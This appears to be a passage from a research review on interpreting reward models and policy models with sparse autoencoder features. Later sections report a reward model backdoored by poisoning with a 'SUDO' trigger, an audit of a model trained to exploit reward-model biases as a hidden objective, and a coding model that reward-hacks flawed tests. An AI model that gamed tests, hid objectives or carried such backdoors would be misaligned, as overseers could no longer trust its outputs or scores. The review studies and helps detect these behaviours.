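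GPT-4o then rated the highest-ranked features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the team kept the 32 that scored 5. On 500 random features, GPT-4o's ratings exactly matched human ratings more than 80% of the time. The selected features include one for refusing to help with illegal acts, one for data privacy and one for insults.

The sign of a feature's contrast score shows whether the feature was more active on the answers raters chose or on those they rejected, which doesn't always match whether the feature represents safe content. Shi and colleagues count one feature as unsafe, although both its descriptions link it to text about avoiding violence and harm. It was more active on rejected answers. In one example, the rejected answer refuses to give tips for a surprise attack in the video game *Dark Souls*, which suggests that raters disliked needless refusals. GPT-4o described the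 feature with the highest contrast score as firing on content that promotes harm, yet that feature was more active on chosen answers. It may instead respond to refusals that mention harmful subjects.

A contrast score uses neither the reward nor w, so it shows only that a feature is associated with the labels. To test the features further, Shi and colleagues used them to edit the training data. A pair scored higher the more its chosen answer activated the safe features, and the less it activated the unsafe features, compared with its rejected answer. They then removed the lowest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the rest. The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions with 4% of the pairs removed.

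| How the team chose the pairs to remove | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| At random | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| By the reward gap | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| By the 32 features | 94.2 | 96.5 |

The gain is small, and the features did best when 4% of the pairs were removed. With random removal, the 1B model scored between 91.2 and 93.0, depending on the fraction removed. But using the features to choose which pairs to remove beat random removal in both models at all five fractions tested, from 2% to 10%. Ranking the pairs with GPT-4o-mini, tested on the 1B model, did worse than the features at every fraction.

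Shi and colleagues also ran the opposite test by swapping the labels of a small share of the highest-scoring pairs. Reward models trained on the altered data were clearly worse at judging safety but about as good at judging ordinary chat. Swapping random pairs did little damage to safety judgments, while swapping pairs chosen by the reward gap damaged both abilities. The features therefore identify pairs that matter specifically for safety.

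Both tests, like the relabelling of refusals by Movva and colleagues, show how the data affects a new reward model. The retraining results would still be valid even if the original reward model used none of the 32 features to compute its scores.

In a small steering experiment, Shi and colleagues multiplied one feature's coefficient by five. The feature fires on refusals and calls for peace. The chosen answers' rewards rose by an average of 1.04 on 20 safety pairs and 0.02 on 20 chat pairs. Multiplying an inactive feature's coefficient by five leaves it at zero, so the difference between safety and chat confirms where the feature fires but not that its effect is specific to safety.

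Multiplying the feature's coefficient by five adds four times its natural value, so if the reward responds linearly, the feature normally contributes only a quarter of the measured increase, or about 0.26, to a chosen answer's score. To show that the feature drives a preference, the team would also need to measure its effect on rejected answers. They report this for only one pair, where the chosen answer's reward rose from 4.72 to 5.94 and the rejected answer's stayed the same. Setting the feature to zero on many pairs, with other features of similar activity as controls, would be a much better test.

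Comparing two versions of the same answer avoids many of the differences between chosen and rejected answers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that when a small wording change reverses a reward model's preference, a distinct set of SAE features becomes unusually active, a difference that is hard to see in the raw activations. However, some of the changes add a stock phrase, so a feature could detect the phrase without causing the reversal.

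### When the features track something else

A contrast between high-reward and low-reward answers picks up every difference between them, including differences unrelated to the quality a researcher wants to study. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) found a clear case of this in the texts that a policy model writes during reinforcement learning. The study did not look inside a reward model, but the same problem can affect the features that *SAFER*'s contrast score selects.

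One study ran 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions through Llama-3.1-8B and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations. It then looked for features that separate good reasoning from bad, measuring separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when the members of each class lie close together and far from the other class, and near 0 when the classes overlap. The score was 0.005 with all the features. It was 0.79 after the study kept only the features that individually separated the classes and projected them into a two-dimensional map.

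The second figure is partly circular because the team chose the features for the property that the score measures. In an SAE that other researchers had trained on ordinary text, no features passed the selection threshold, and the 50 most different features gave a score of only 0.02. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their own SAE had fitted this particular set of texts.

They then tested classifiers that used no activations. One that used only words and short phrases separated high-reward from low-reward solutions with an AUROC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts. Another reached 0.70 using only the text's length, whether the reasoning section ended properly, and whether the final answer was in a box, as the format required. The answer was boxed in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones, so a feature that only detected the box would have an AUROC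 of (1 + 0.99 − 0.69)/2 = 0.65.

Nagilla and colleagues therefore attribute most of the separation to completeness, meaning whether the solution reached a well-formed answer. Their evidence for completeness is weaker than their evidence that something other than reasoning could be responsible. When they deleted the digits and the words that signal a final answer, the word-based classifier still reached 0.83. The solutions may also differ in subject, difficulty or style. They found two features they could describe, one for symbolic mathematics and one for procedural words such as "formula" and "remember", and either could reflect the kind of problem as easily as the quality of the reasoning.

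Completeness may also be a real cause of the reward. A solution that stops halfway has no final answer to check, so it probably deserves a low score. In that case, a feature for complete solutions would correctly explain why some texts scored higher, and the only mistake would be calling it a reasoning feature. A developer who strengthened this feature to reward better reasoning might get more boxed answers without getting more correct ones.

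Nagilla and colleagues didn't ablate or steer any features. A simple first check would be to compare only solutions of similar length that have both a finished reasoning section and a boxed answer, and see which features still differ. In a reward model, researchers could then delete the last line of a correct solution. If the reward and a feature's activation both fall, they could restore the activation to its earlier value and see how much of the reward returns.

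## Changing a reward model through its features

If a feature drives a preference, removing the feature should weaken that preference and leave the reward model's other judgements unchanged. Researchers who edit a reward model through its features are therefore testing an explanation of its preferences, even if they only want to repair a fault.

### Zeroing ten formatting features

Reward models often give higher scores to answers written in Markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and lists. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this bias from six reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B without retraining them. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, plus a copy of each with the same wording but no markup. They ran both versions through the reward model, used public SAEs trained on the base Llama model to get each feature's coefficient on every token, and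 averaged these over the tokens.

For each feature j, they took the average difference between the two versions and the variance of that difference, and rescaled both to lie between 0 and 1. If μ_j is the rescaled average and v_j the rescaled variance, the strength–stability score is

score_j = μ_j / (v_j + ε),

where ε is a small constant. A feature scores highly if it responds to Markdown strongly and by a similar amount in every pair. A weak feature can also score highly if it is very steady. With ε at 0.01, a feature with an average of 0.9 and a variance of 0.5 scores 1.8, while one with 0.1 and 0.01 scores 5. Like *SAFER*'s contrast score, the formula leaves out the reward, so a high score shows only an association with formatting.

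Sun and colleagues set the ten highest-scoring features to zero and replaced the activations with the edited reconstruction. They tested the result on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to score a correct answer above an incorrect one. The table gives the six models' average accuracy in per cent.

| Split | Better-formatted answer | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The correct one | 88.1 | 83.0 |
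| Normal | Neither | 74.2 | 73.1 |
| Hard | The incorrect one | 46.2 | 53.5 |

Accuracy on the hard split rose in all six models, by 7.3 points on average. Accuracy on the easy split fell, which also supports the explanation, because the original models had probably got some of those pairs right only by relying on formatting. Accuracy on the normal split fell only slightly in every model, so the edit did little damage to judgements of content.

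The ten features don't account for the whole bias. Zeroing them shrank the accuracy gap between the easy and hard splits from 41.9 points to 29.5, so about 70% of it remained. If the features accounted for all of the bias and the splits differed only in formatting, the gap should have closed. Some of the remaining gap may come from other differences in style, such as length. In Skywork, zeroing more features (up to 50) brought accuracy on the two splits closer together.

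The method also worked on a reward model based on Gemma, where accuracy on the hard split rose from 39.1% to 44.8%. In a separate politeness test, the team added phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 mathematics and coding pairs. Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, and zeroing ten politeness features raised it to 66.0%. But this rise is only ten pairs, and the team doesn't report the edited model's accuracy on the original pairs, which would show whether the edit improved accuracy in general.

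### What reconstruction changes by itself

Sun and colleagues found that reconstruction alone shifts Skywork's reward by 0.65 to 1.14, depending on the layer. An equal shift in both answers' rewards would cancel out. But if reconstruction lowers a Markdown answer's reward by 1.0 and a plain answer's by 0.4, Markdown's advantage shrinks by 0.6 even though no formatting feature has been changed. This could happen if the SAEs reconstruct markup less accurately than prose.

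The right baseline is therefore the full reconstruction, as in Delisle and Tan's ablations. Sun and colleagues instead compare their edited models with the originals, so the gains they report combine the effects of reconstruction and of zeroing the features.

Another of their tests partly addresses whether reconstruction alone explains the gain. When they chose the features using 100 pairs instead of 500, six of the ten stayed the same. The edit still involved reconstruction, but Skywork's accuracy on the hard split rose by only 1.4 points instead of 9.2. Reconstruction alone therefore probably doesn't explain the larger gain, although the two sets of features may have come from different layers. The result also depends heavily on which features are chosen, since replacing four of them removed most of the gain.

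Sun and colleagues conclude that an SAE is necessary because a simpler edit reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. They took the average difference between the activations on Markdown and plain answers and subtracted it from every answer's activations at each target layer. This is a weak comparison because the edit subtracts the same vector from both answers. If the later layers were linear, both rewards would change equally and the preference would stay the same. The drop in accuracy suggests that repeated subtraction pushed the activations far outside their normal range. Removing only the component along the formatting direction, at a single layer, would be a fairer comparison.

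### Whether the formatting bias is shallow

Most of the 100 highest-scoring features were in layers 1 to 3, and Sun and colleagues conclude that reward models encode formatting bias in their early layers. But they searched only layers 0 to 9 of 32 because the reconstructions became much worse after that, so the experiment can't show whether later layers also contain formatting features.

They attribute the poor reconstructions to reward training, which may have changed the later layers more than the early ones. But they report that the SAEs' errors on Skywork closely match those on the base model. If so, the poor reconstructions are mostly due to the SAEs or to the measure, which doesn't adjust for activations growing from layer to layer.

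Even within the first ten layers, the score favours features that respond to individual tokens. One selected feature fires on the double asterisks that mark bold text. A feature for well-organised answers might fire on only a few tokens, so its average activation over the whole answer would be small.

Zeroing an early detector for asterisks keeps information about them from every later layer. The edit would therefore have much the same effect whether the reward model turns that information into a preference at layer 3 or layer 25. The experiment helps to locate where the model detects formatting, but not where it comes to prefer formatting. Deleting the markup from the answers before scoring them would be a useful comparison.

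The team also applied the ten features chosen for Skywork to the other five reward models. These features raised the Tulu reward model's accuracy on the hard split from 33.9% to 62.3%, while Tulu's own ten had raised it only to 44.2%. Both sets came from the same SAEs, so the search on Tulu had ranked some features below others that had smaller effects. Skywork's features also lowered Tulu's accuracy on the normal split more than Tulu's own did, from 73.8% to 63.4%.

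### A reward made of features

Zhang and colleagues avoid reconstruction by making the reward itself a weighted sum of feature coefficients:

r = Σ zᵢwᵢ

SARM has no decoder, so it has no reconstruction error. Feature i contributes exactly zᵢwᵢ to the score, and a developer can change that contribution by editing the weight wᵢ.

To build the reward model, they trained a TopK SAE on the middle layer of a Llama-3 model. They used only the last token of each sentence, hoping to get features for the meaning of whole sentences instead of single words. They then discarded the later layers, froze the encoder, and trained the layers beneath it and the weights wᵢ on about 80,000 preference pairs. The model computes the reward from the last token of the answer.

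On RewardBench 2, the version built from an 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 with only half of the original layers. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. Two versions built from a 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.5 and 64.2.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the reward model still scored 68.4, compared with 71.5 for an SAE trained on all tokens. The trained features helped, but the high score doesn't show that the reward model needs interpretable features, because the layers beneath can apparently learn to work with whatever is placed above them.

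Because of this flexibility, a feature may not mean the same thing after reward training. Freezing the encoder fixes the direction that each feature reads, but the layers beneath can change which texts produce activations in that direction. Suppose a feature reads the first coordinate, and before reward training only polite refusals have the activation (2, 0). If the feature's weight is positive, training can raise the reward for a good mathematics answer by moving that answer's activation towards (2, 0). The "refusal" feature then fires on mathematics too.

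Zhang and colleagues labelled the features after reward training, so the labels describe the finished model. Some features are broad. One, described as covering ethical considerations, also fires when the assistant offers to answer more questions. Another covers general advice about technology and science. They may have been this broad before reward training, which lasted only about 470 steps. Comparing each feature's coefficients on the same texts before and after reward training would show how much its meaning had changed.

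To test whether the reward could be controlled, *SAFER* used its contrast score to select the feature most associated with safe answers, and multiplied that feature's weight by a constant. The rewards for the chosen answers to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of rewards for all other answers hardly changed.

As with *SAFER*'s steering experiment, this mainly shows where the feature fires, because changing an inactive feature's weight has no effect. Even this evidence is weaker than it looks. The comparison group combined rejected safety answers with answers to every other kind of prompt, and a rise limited to the rejected safety answers would be hard to see in such a large group. Counting how many preferences changed in each category would be a better test.

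### A small reward head on a frozen model

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, freeze the whole language model so its features can't change meaning during reward training. They run chosen and rejected answers through the model and count how often each SAE feature is active at the last token. They keep the 128 features whose frequency on chosen answers most exceeds their frequency on rejected ones, and the 128 with the largest difference in the other direction.

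They then take the dot product of the activation with each of these 256 decoder directions and feed the results into a small neural network, which produces the reward. This network has about 130,000 parameters, less than 1% of the number that the competing methods train. Its loss for a pair is

max(0, γ − (r_c − r_r)),

where r_c and r_r are the rewards for the chosen and rejected answers. The loss is zero once the chosen answer leads by at least γ.

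The table shows percentage accuracy for Gemma-2-9B with different inputs to the network. Each reward model learned from about 1,000 preference pairs. SafeRLHF and Red-Teaming concern safety, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
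| SAE coefficients | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Whole activation | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

The selected directions were only 1.4 to 2.9 points better than random ones. Information about these preferences seems to be spread so widely through the activation that a few hundred random directions capture most of it. The high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected features have a special role in the preferences.

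The selected directions had a small advantage when Liu and colleagues used the reward models to filter training data for a policy model. The policy model scored 79.9% on SafeRLHF after filtering with the selected directions, 78.7% after filtering with the whole activation, and 78.1% with no filtering. Liu and colleagues suggest that the selected directions are less sensitive to differences between human-labelled answers and the policy model's own. However, they didn't include random directions in this comparison, so the advantage may come from using fewer inputs.

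SparseRM's scores are also harder to explain than SARM's because they are not sums of separate contributions from features. A dot product reflects the activity of any feature with an overlapping direction, and the network combines the 256 inputs nonlinearly.

### Preferences that reverse after rewording

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses SAE features to detect and correct preferences that reverse after a small change in wording. The study produces such reversals in three ways:

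- GPT-4o rewords the tokens to which the reward is most sensitive, until the preference reverses or 15 rounds have passed.
- A script adds a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one.
- The word "SUDO" in the prompt triggers a backdoor that other researchers had planted in one reward model by poisoning its training data.

On HH-RLHF, rewording reversed 41% of the preferences that Skywork-V2-8B originally got right. The trigger reversed 92.5% in the poisoned model. The added phrases are less convincing evidence of instability, because a warning that an answer may be misleading gives the reader new information. A reward model that lowers the score in response isn't clearly making a mistake.

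For feature j, the study averages the coefficient over each answer's tokens and takes the absolute difference between the two answers, d_j. The feature counts as unstable if the average d_j over many pairs changes by more than a chosen threshold when the text changes. For example, if a feature's coefficients on the two answers are 1.0 and 0.2 before rewording and 0.3 and 0.3 afterwards, d_j falls from 0.8 to zero. If the two coefficients swap instead, d_j stays at 0.8 and the feature counts as stable, although the swap could easily reverse a preference. The definition also leaves out the reward, so an unstable feature may not affect the score at all.

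To detect reversals, the study trains a small classifier on these differences. On reworded HH-RLHF pairs in Skywork-V2-8B, the classifier was 94.6% accurate with SAE features and 50.9% accurate with raw activations. Averaging may explain part of this gap, because positive and negative values in raw activations can cancel, while SAE coefficients are never negative, so their average still reflects how often a feature fired. Accuracy with SAE features fell to 72.5% when Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o, so the classifier had probably learned some of GPT-4o's habits.

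The study corrects reversals in two ways. Feature steering suppresses the 200 features whose activity rises most in the altered texts, using the SAE's reconstruction. Residual correction leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a learned weighted sum of the SAE coefficients to its score. The table shows the percentage of reversed preferences that each method restored in the poisoned reward model on HH-RLHF.

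| Method | Rewording | Added phrases | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, selected features | 35.4 | 50.4 | 95.1 |
| Steering, random features | 34.8 | 27.0 | 14.1 |
| Correction from SAE features | 26.6 | 92.0 | 21.3 |
| Correction from raw activations | 18.6 | 74.9 | 14.0 |

The backdoor result is good evidence that the selected features play a causal role, because suppressing them restored almost every preference, while suppressing random features restored few. For rewording, suppressing the selected features worked no better than suppressing random ones. The rewording stops as soon as the preference reverses, which leaves many pairs almost tied, so nearly any disturbance could reverse some of them again.

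Residual correction probably did badly on the backdoor because the trigger is in the prompt, so features that respond to it add nearly the same correction to both answers. Steering can remove the trigger's signal before later layers use it. The success of residual correction on added phrases doesn't show that the original reward model relied on those features, because the correction is effectively a second reward model trained to fix the first one's mistakes.

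Steering also seriously damaged performance elsewhere. In a Skywork-V2 model based on Qwen3-4B, suppressing the features linked to rewording lowered the RewardBench 2 score from 83.0 to 59.6. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 73.2% to 37.2%, but accuracy on safety rose slightly. Reconstruction is probably the cause, since the study trained its SAEs only on HH-RLHF conversations, which contain many safety questions. Suppressing the features linked to added phrases lowered the overall score by about as much. Residual correction, which does not alter the activations, hardly changed the score.

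### Features learned apart from the reward

All these methods use SAEs trained to reconstruct activations, with no reward term in the loss. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, object that features learned this way need not matter to preferences. For example, an SAE can lower its loss by representing the subject of the prompt, which is the same for both answers. Choosing the SAE's training texts by reward, as Nagilla and colleagues did, doesn't remove the problem, because the loss still doesn't include the reward.

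Wang and colleagues instead train 20 scoring heads, called experts, and a router that sets each expert's weight based on the prompt. Extra penalties push the router to use few experts at a time and the experts to score answers differently from one another. On a large preference dataset, this model was 83.8% accurate and SARM was 75.7% accurate. The correlation between an expert's description and its actual use averaged 0.38, compared with 0.09 for SARM's features.

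We can learn little about the experts from the difference in accuracy, because they were added to an existing reward model on which a single ordinary head reached 83.5%. An expert's description, such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", covers the prompts on which the router uses that expert, but doesn't explain why the expert prefers one answer to another. By contrast, some of SARM's features describe the answers themselves, including one for incorrect or irrelevant responses.

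Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that SARM's features do matter to preferences. They adapted each model to particular tastes, such as humour or scientific rigour, using 50 examples of each. SARM's accuracy rose by 15.3 points on average, but unevenly, with a gain of 50.4 on humour and a loss of 14.6 on factual accuracy. The sparse experts gained 25.8 points on average, while experts that also learned from preferences but without the extra penalties gained only 9.6.

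The objection is therefore right that a feature's presence in an SAE is no evidence that it affects the reward, but the backdoor experiment shows that some features do affect it. Researchers can test each feature with the decomposition in Nadaf's library at the last layer and with ablation at earlier layers.

Training features on the reward would also make some biases harder to find. If raters tend to choose answers that are both accurate and well formatted, a feature trained to predict their choices could combine the two qualities. The asterisk detector in *SteerRM* is useful because it fires on asterisks whether or not they raise the score.

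## Reward, value and hidden aims inside the policy model

A reward model's activations must contain a reward because the model has to compute one, but a policy model can learn to write high-scoring answers without estimating their scores, so it need not represent reward at all.

If researchers find a signal in a policy model that looks like a reward, it could represent several things. In a chat model that plays a game for points, the signal may track the points the model has just received. It may track value, meaning the points the model can expect from now on, which can be high even after a move that earned nothing. It may reflect what developers rewarded during training, which may have nothing to do with the game. Or it may track which option the model favours when it has a choice.

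| What the signal might represent | What would single it out |
|---|---|
| Reward just received | It changes with the points in the prompt, even if the prospects stay the same |
| Expected value | It changes with the prospects, even if the points stay the same |
| What trainers rewarded | It differs between copies of the model trained on different rewards, even on the same text |
| What the model favours | It changes when a prompt changes the model's choices, even though its training stays the same |

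Passing one of these tests shows only an association, so researchers still have to intervene on the signal. They also need to measure a model's preferences by its choices, because what it says it prefers may not match what it chooses. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) therefore had 20 models carry out the tasks they picked.

### A temporal-difference feature

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for value and for the error signal that updates it. They compared Llama 3 70B with Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards. A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action it receives a reward r, reaches a new state s′ and computes the temporal-difference error:

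δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and γ sets how much future rewards count. It then adds αδ to Q(s, a), where α is the learning rate. A positive error means that things went better than expected.

In the main task, Llama chose left or right twice per episode. The first choice led to an apple or an orange and always earned zero points, and the second earned points that depended on the route. The prompt listed the earlier episodes as text.

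Suppose a learner assigns a value of 2 to going left and 6 to the best action at the apple. With the study's settings of γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, reaching the apple gives an error of 0 + 0.99 × 6 − 2 = 3.94, so the value of going left rises to 2.39. If the learner then takes the best action and earns 9 points, the error is 9 − 6 = 3, and that action's value rises to 6.3. The first error is large even though the reward is zero, so this task can separate the error from the reward just received.

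Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes of each. It did much better than chance and often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version did not. The team fitted three simple learners to Llama's choices. Q-learning predicted them best, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 (lower is better), followed by a myopic learner with γ = 0 at 2,864. A learner that only repeated earlier choices scored 5,745, worse than chance.

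Averaged over the roughly 4,600 choices that Llama itself made, the gap of 135 means that Q-learning gave each choice a probability about 3% higher than the myopic learner did. The average is small partly because the two learners work the same way at the second choice, which no further choices follow. The first choice is never rewarded, so a myopic learner has no basis for favouring either direction there.

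The team trained a separate SAE on the output of each of Llama's 80 layers. The training data included versions of the task where the rewards or routes changed midway, which should cause large errors. The feature that best matched the Q-learner's error was in layer 34. Its correlation with the error was 0.58, so it shared about a third of the error's variance. Its activity jumped when Llama reached an unexpected state or received an unexpected reward.

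They then replaced the activations in block 34 with the SAE's reconstruction and set this feature to zero before each choice. Llama earned significantly fewer points, and its choices fitted Q-learning less well. When they instead zeroed the feature in that block with the lowest correlation with the error, the choices fitted Q-learning as well as before. Both edits used the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error can't explain the difference. But the team didn't match the two features for activity, so zeroing the control feature may have removed little.

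In another test, they set the error feature to −10. Features in later blocks then correlated much less with both values and errors. A ReLU feature never has a negative coefficient, so this edit creates a state that the SAE could not produce. Setting the feature to zero gives better evidence of its normal role.

### Other agents' rewards, and no rewards

The result also held in a grid world, where Llama had a different role. Fifty Q-learners each learned to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid, and Llama had to predict their moves. It predicted the same moves less accurately when the prompt gave random rewards, so it was using the reward information. Demircan and colleagues then zeroed four features from four blocks. Each feature had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the error. Llama's predictions became significantly worse, while zeroing four poorly correlated features in the same blocks had very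 little effect.

Any values that Llama represented here were those of the agent described in its input. The features are therefore evidence that a language model can track how rewards shape behaviour, but not that the model itself values those rewards.

Another experiment had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 words and predicted the next word. Temporal-difference learning can also estimate which states are likely to come up later, and features matched the errors of such a learner with a correlation of up to 0.60. Zeroing the best-matching feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, out of a possible 25%. A "temporal-difference feature" may therefore be part of a general method for learning patterns from a prompt, including patterns in rewards.

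### Whether a match shows a computation

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about the striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed that even weak correlations over time in a neuron's activity can make it falsely appear to track an action's value. Activity and learned values both drift slowly, so over a short session they can look connected even when they are unrelated. A later study, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, accepts that this makes it hard to demonstrate that a neuron really tracks value.

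Llama's error feature is less vulnerable to this problem because errors jump when the rewards change. It is still vulnerable, though, because the team averaged each error over the last four moves, which makes neighbouring errors alike, and chose the best match from features in 80 blocks. Correlating the feature's activity in one game with the errors from other games would be a useful check. If the correlation stayed near 0.58, it would come from something all the games share, such as errors shrinking as learning proceeds.

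Slow drift can't explain why zeroing the feature hurt Llama's play. But zeroing a feature for surprise, or for the points just received, could also have hurt it. While the expected value stays at 6, the error is the points minus 6, so a feature for points would match it perfectly. Researchers could separate the two by keeping the last outcome at 9 points and changing the earlier episodes, so that Llama should expect 9 in one prompt and 3 in another. Of the two, only an error feature should respond differently to these prompts.

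Temporal-difference learning also predicts that strengthening the error feature after a move should make Llama more likely to repeat that move in that state, with much less effect on its other choices. A lower total score doesn't show this. The experiments support the claim that Llama needs a signal resembling an error. Showing that it runs this algorithm would also require finding a circuit that connects the error to the updated values. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found such a circuit, and that they studied only one model, with SAEs trained separately for each task.

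Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, made a related claim about a model's own chance of success. They used single numbers in the residual stream, which they call neurons, instead of SAE features. They trained a probe (a small network that reads activations) to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, then picked the 1% of neurons with the largest weights in the probe. When they zeroed these neurons in one early layer at a time of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried, compared with 74.6% when they zeroed random neurons.

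The drop in accuracy, to 1.2% in layer 5, seems too large to come from the loss of a success estimate alone. A model without this estimate might give up at the wrong time, but it should still be able to do algebra. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary and note that the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large values, like the outliers that Delisle and Tan found. Accuracy on factual questions hardly changed when they zeroed the neurons in layer 2, which is evidence against general damage. However, this test could miss such damage because factual answers are short, whereas small errors can build up over a long calculation.

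### What training rewarded

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find trained-in rewards in a policy model's activations. The researchers trained three small models to continue film reviews, using a reward they knew exactly. The reward was the sum of human ratings for the words in the text, from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive), divided by five and limited to between −10 and 10. They also trained these models and a larger one, Gemma-2b, on preference pairs that favoured either helpful and harmless answers or toxic ones.

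They trained SAEs on the five feed-forward layers that had changed most, and fed the SAEs' outputs to a probe. To get training examples, they wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of a text, such as "That movie was great", "okay" and "awful". They took the distance between the activations on the neutral version and on each of the others as the reward implicit in the model, and assigned the plus or minus sign themselves.

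For the models trained on preference pairs, the probes separated positive from negative texts with at least 99.8% accuracy. This accuracy is weak evidence that the models had learned the reward. In the toxicity task, the team swapped the labels because training had favoured toxic answers, and the probes did equally well. The probes only had to tell toxic text from harmless text, which they could probably also do in a model without feedback training. Running the same probe on the original models would have tested this.

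The film-review task was harder because the probe had to recover the ratings of individual words. It got the sign right for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. But the rank correlation between predicted and true ratings was only 0.02 to 0.09, and it was statistically significant in just one of the three models. A rank correlation of 0.09 means that the probe put about 55% of word pairs in the right order. In one model, the probe gave "precious" a rating of −0.8 when the true rating was 2.7. Either the model had learned the wrong rating or the probe had decoded it incorrectly, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

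When the team also zeroed features that GPT-4 judged relevant to the task, the average reward for reviews fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. They report no comparison with zeroing random features. In their first Pythia experiments, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues found that 21 of 50 feature descriptions were about opinions of films after training, compared with 13 before. They cautioned that this didn't show that the model had internalised the reward.

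Another approach infers the reward from behaviour alone. Standard training on human feedback maximises the reward while penalising departures from the original model. In the ideal case, the difference in reward between two answers to a prompt is therefore proportional to the difference in how much training changed their log probabilities. If training raises one answer's probability from 1% to 3% and leaves another's at 2%, the first answer's reward is higher by ln 3 (about 1.1) times the strength of the penalty.

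In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to distinguish a trained model's answers from the original model's, and used its score as an estimate of the reward. In their tests, the estimate correlated with the true reward at 0.89 or higher. They applied an SAE to this network, identified the features that contributed unusually much to the scores of known bad answers, and retrained the policy model without those contributions, which reduced the bad behaviour.

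These features belong to the network that estimates the reward, so the experiment changed the policy's training signal and not the policy's features. Any change in behaviour can be described as maximising some reward, even if nothing inside the model represents that reward. The team also acknowledges that different rewards can lead to the same policy.

### An audit for a hidden objective

Finding an unknown objective is harder than checking for a known one. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, then asked colleagues who didn't know about this training to investigate it. The training texts described 52 invented biases, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these biases. It also began to exploit some it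 had only read about, so it had learned something more general than the individual behaviours it was trained on.

Three of the four teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included SAE features, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

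Features can suggest what to search for in such an audit. If a feature for text about reward models fires while the model is writing a recipe, an investigator has a lead that few people would have guessed. But the three successful teams also had training documents that described the biases in plain words, so their success doesn't show that they needed the features. An audit could measure what the features add by giving some teams the data without an SAE and others an SAE without the data.

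To show that a feature for reward models causes the behaviour, investigators would also have to ablate it and see whether the chocolate disappears from the recipes.

### Directions behind reward hacking

A model is reward hacking when it raises its score without doing the intended task. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) intervened on directions linked to reward hacking, although these were not SAE features. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems and based its reward on an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. One loophole was to return an object that counts as equal to anything. By the end of training, about 65% of the model's solutions passed these tests but failed the complete set.

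The team showed the model finished solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how it might exploit them. For each question, they subtracted the average activation before poor answers from the average before good ones. Removing all three resulting directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Accuracy on programming problems without the flawed tests fell only from 61% to 59%. As a further control, they removed a direction for success at coding, which lowered this accuracy to 44%.

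The intervention didn't make the model solve the problems honestly. It also reduced the number of partly correct solutions that passed the flawed tests, and ordinary failures became more common. The directions therefore seem to encode what the tests accept, which the model uses in both kinds of solution.

In another experiment, the team switched the reward to the complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the model could still identify the loopholes about as well as before. When the team brought back the flawed tests after 80 training steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A model's behaviour under its current reward can therefore fail to show what it learned from an earlier one.

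### What a model chooses

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, had each model choose which to do, and used the choices to score each task. They then fitted a linear probe to predict these scores. The probe is a single direction in activation space rather than an SAE feature. On new tasks, the Gemma probe's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87.

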